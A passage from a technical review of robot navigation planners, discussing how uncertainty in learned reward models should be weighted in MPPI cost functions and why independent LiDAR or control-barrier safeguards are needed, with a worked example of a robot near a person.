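At twice the typical distance, the learned term would have half its normal weight. HALO already computes suitable features with DINOv2, but Seneviratne and colleagues did not try such a rule. Tian and colleagues found that they couldn't use a similar distance to tell failing plans from successful ones, because the planner had already optimised the predicted states to look right. The distance may work better on camera images, which don't depend on the plan under consideration.

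Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ELLIPSE*, did something close to this on a real stair-climbing robot. A network uses LiDAR data to predict a series of waypoints and a region of uncertainty around each. To compute the cost, MPPI divides the robot's distance from a waypoint by the size of that region and squares the result. At 0.5 m from a waypoint, the cost is 25 if the uncertainty is 0.1 m but only 1 if it is 0.5 m, so an uncertain waypoint hardly constrains the robot. The planner also keeps earlier, more confident waypoints so that it can tolerate an occasional bad prediction.

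Dong and colleagues found that their uncertainty estimates were well calibrated on the training data but too small on test data. They corrected this with isotonic regression, using held-out examples to learn how much to enlarge the regions without changing their order. The correction assumes that errors on new stairs will be about as large as those on the held-out ones. On real staircases, they report higher success rates and better coverage than competing methods.

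The planner treats an unfamiliar scene as neutral if λ is reduced, and as bad if the cost is pessimistic. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) makes the same distinction for terrain, since unfamiliar ground may be easy to cross. It keeps the uncertainty in a separate map layer, so engineers can change the uncertainty penalty without retraining the predictor.

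Treating a scene as neutral is safe only if the rest of the planner still avoids obstacles. This could go wrong in HALO's planner. Suppose someone is standing in front of the robot in unusual light, and the reward model is uncertain but correctly rates driving on at −4, slowing down at −3 and turning at 1. The hand-engineered costs are the same as in the earlier example, where the goal was straight ahead.

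| Candidate | Hand-engineered cost | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.88 | 1.68 | 1.28 |
| Slow down | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Turn left | 1.68 | 1.48 | 1.58 |

The robot turns away from the person at the normal weight but drives straight at them at half the weight, because HALO's planner has no other obstacle cost. A LiDAR-based braking test ahead of the scoring step would remove the straight candidate before it became dangerous, whatever the value of λ. The robot might be less polite in an unfamiliar scene, but it could still stop.

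Tests on a humanoid robot support keeping an independent safeguard. In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026), a learned navigation policy had no collisions with solid obstacles like those in its training. It collided in two of ten trials with ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out, and in four of ten with thin hanging tubes. When a control barrier function checked its commands, it had no collisions with any of these obstacles.

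A fallback that gives the robot a new destination also needs checking. Before planning a path, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) discards fallback goals in places its cost functions mark as unsafe.

The fallback should also use a different sensor from the reward model where possible. Poor light can cause errors in both a camera-based reward and a camera-based obstacle detector, but darkness doesn't affect a LiDAR. In a glass hallway, however, the LiDAR is the weaker sensor. If the scene also looks unfamiliar there, reducing λ would give less weight to the only part of the planner that might detect the glass, so the robot should slow down or stop instead.
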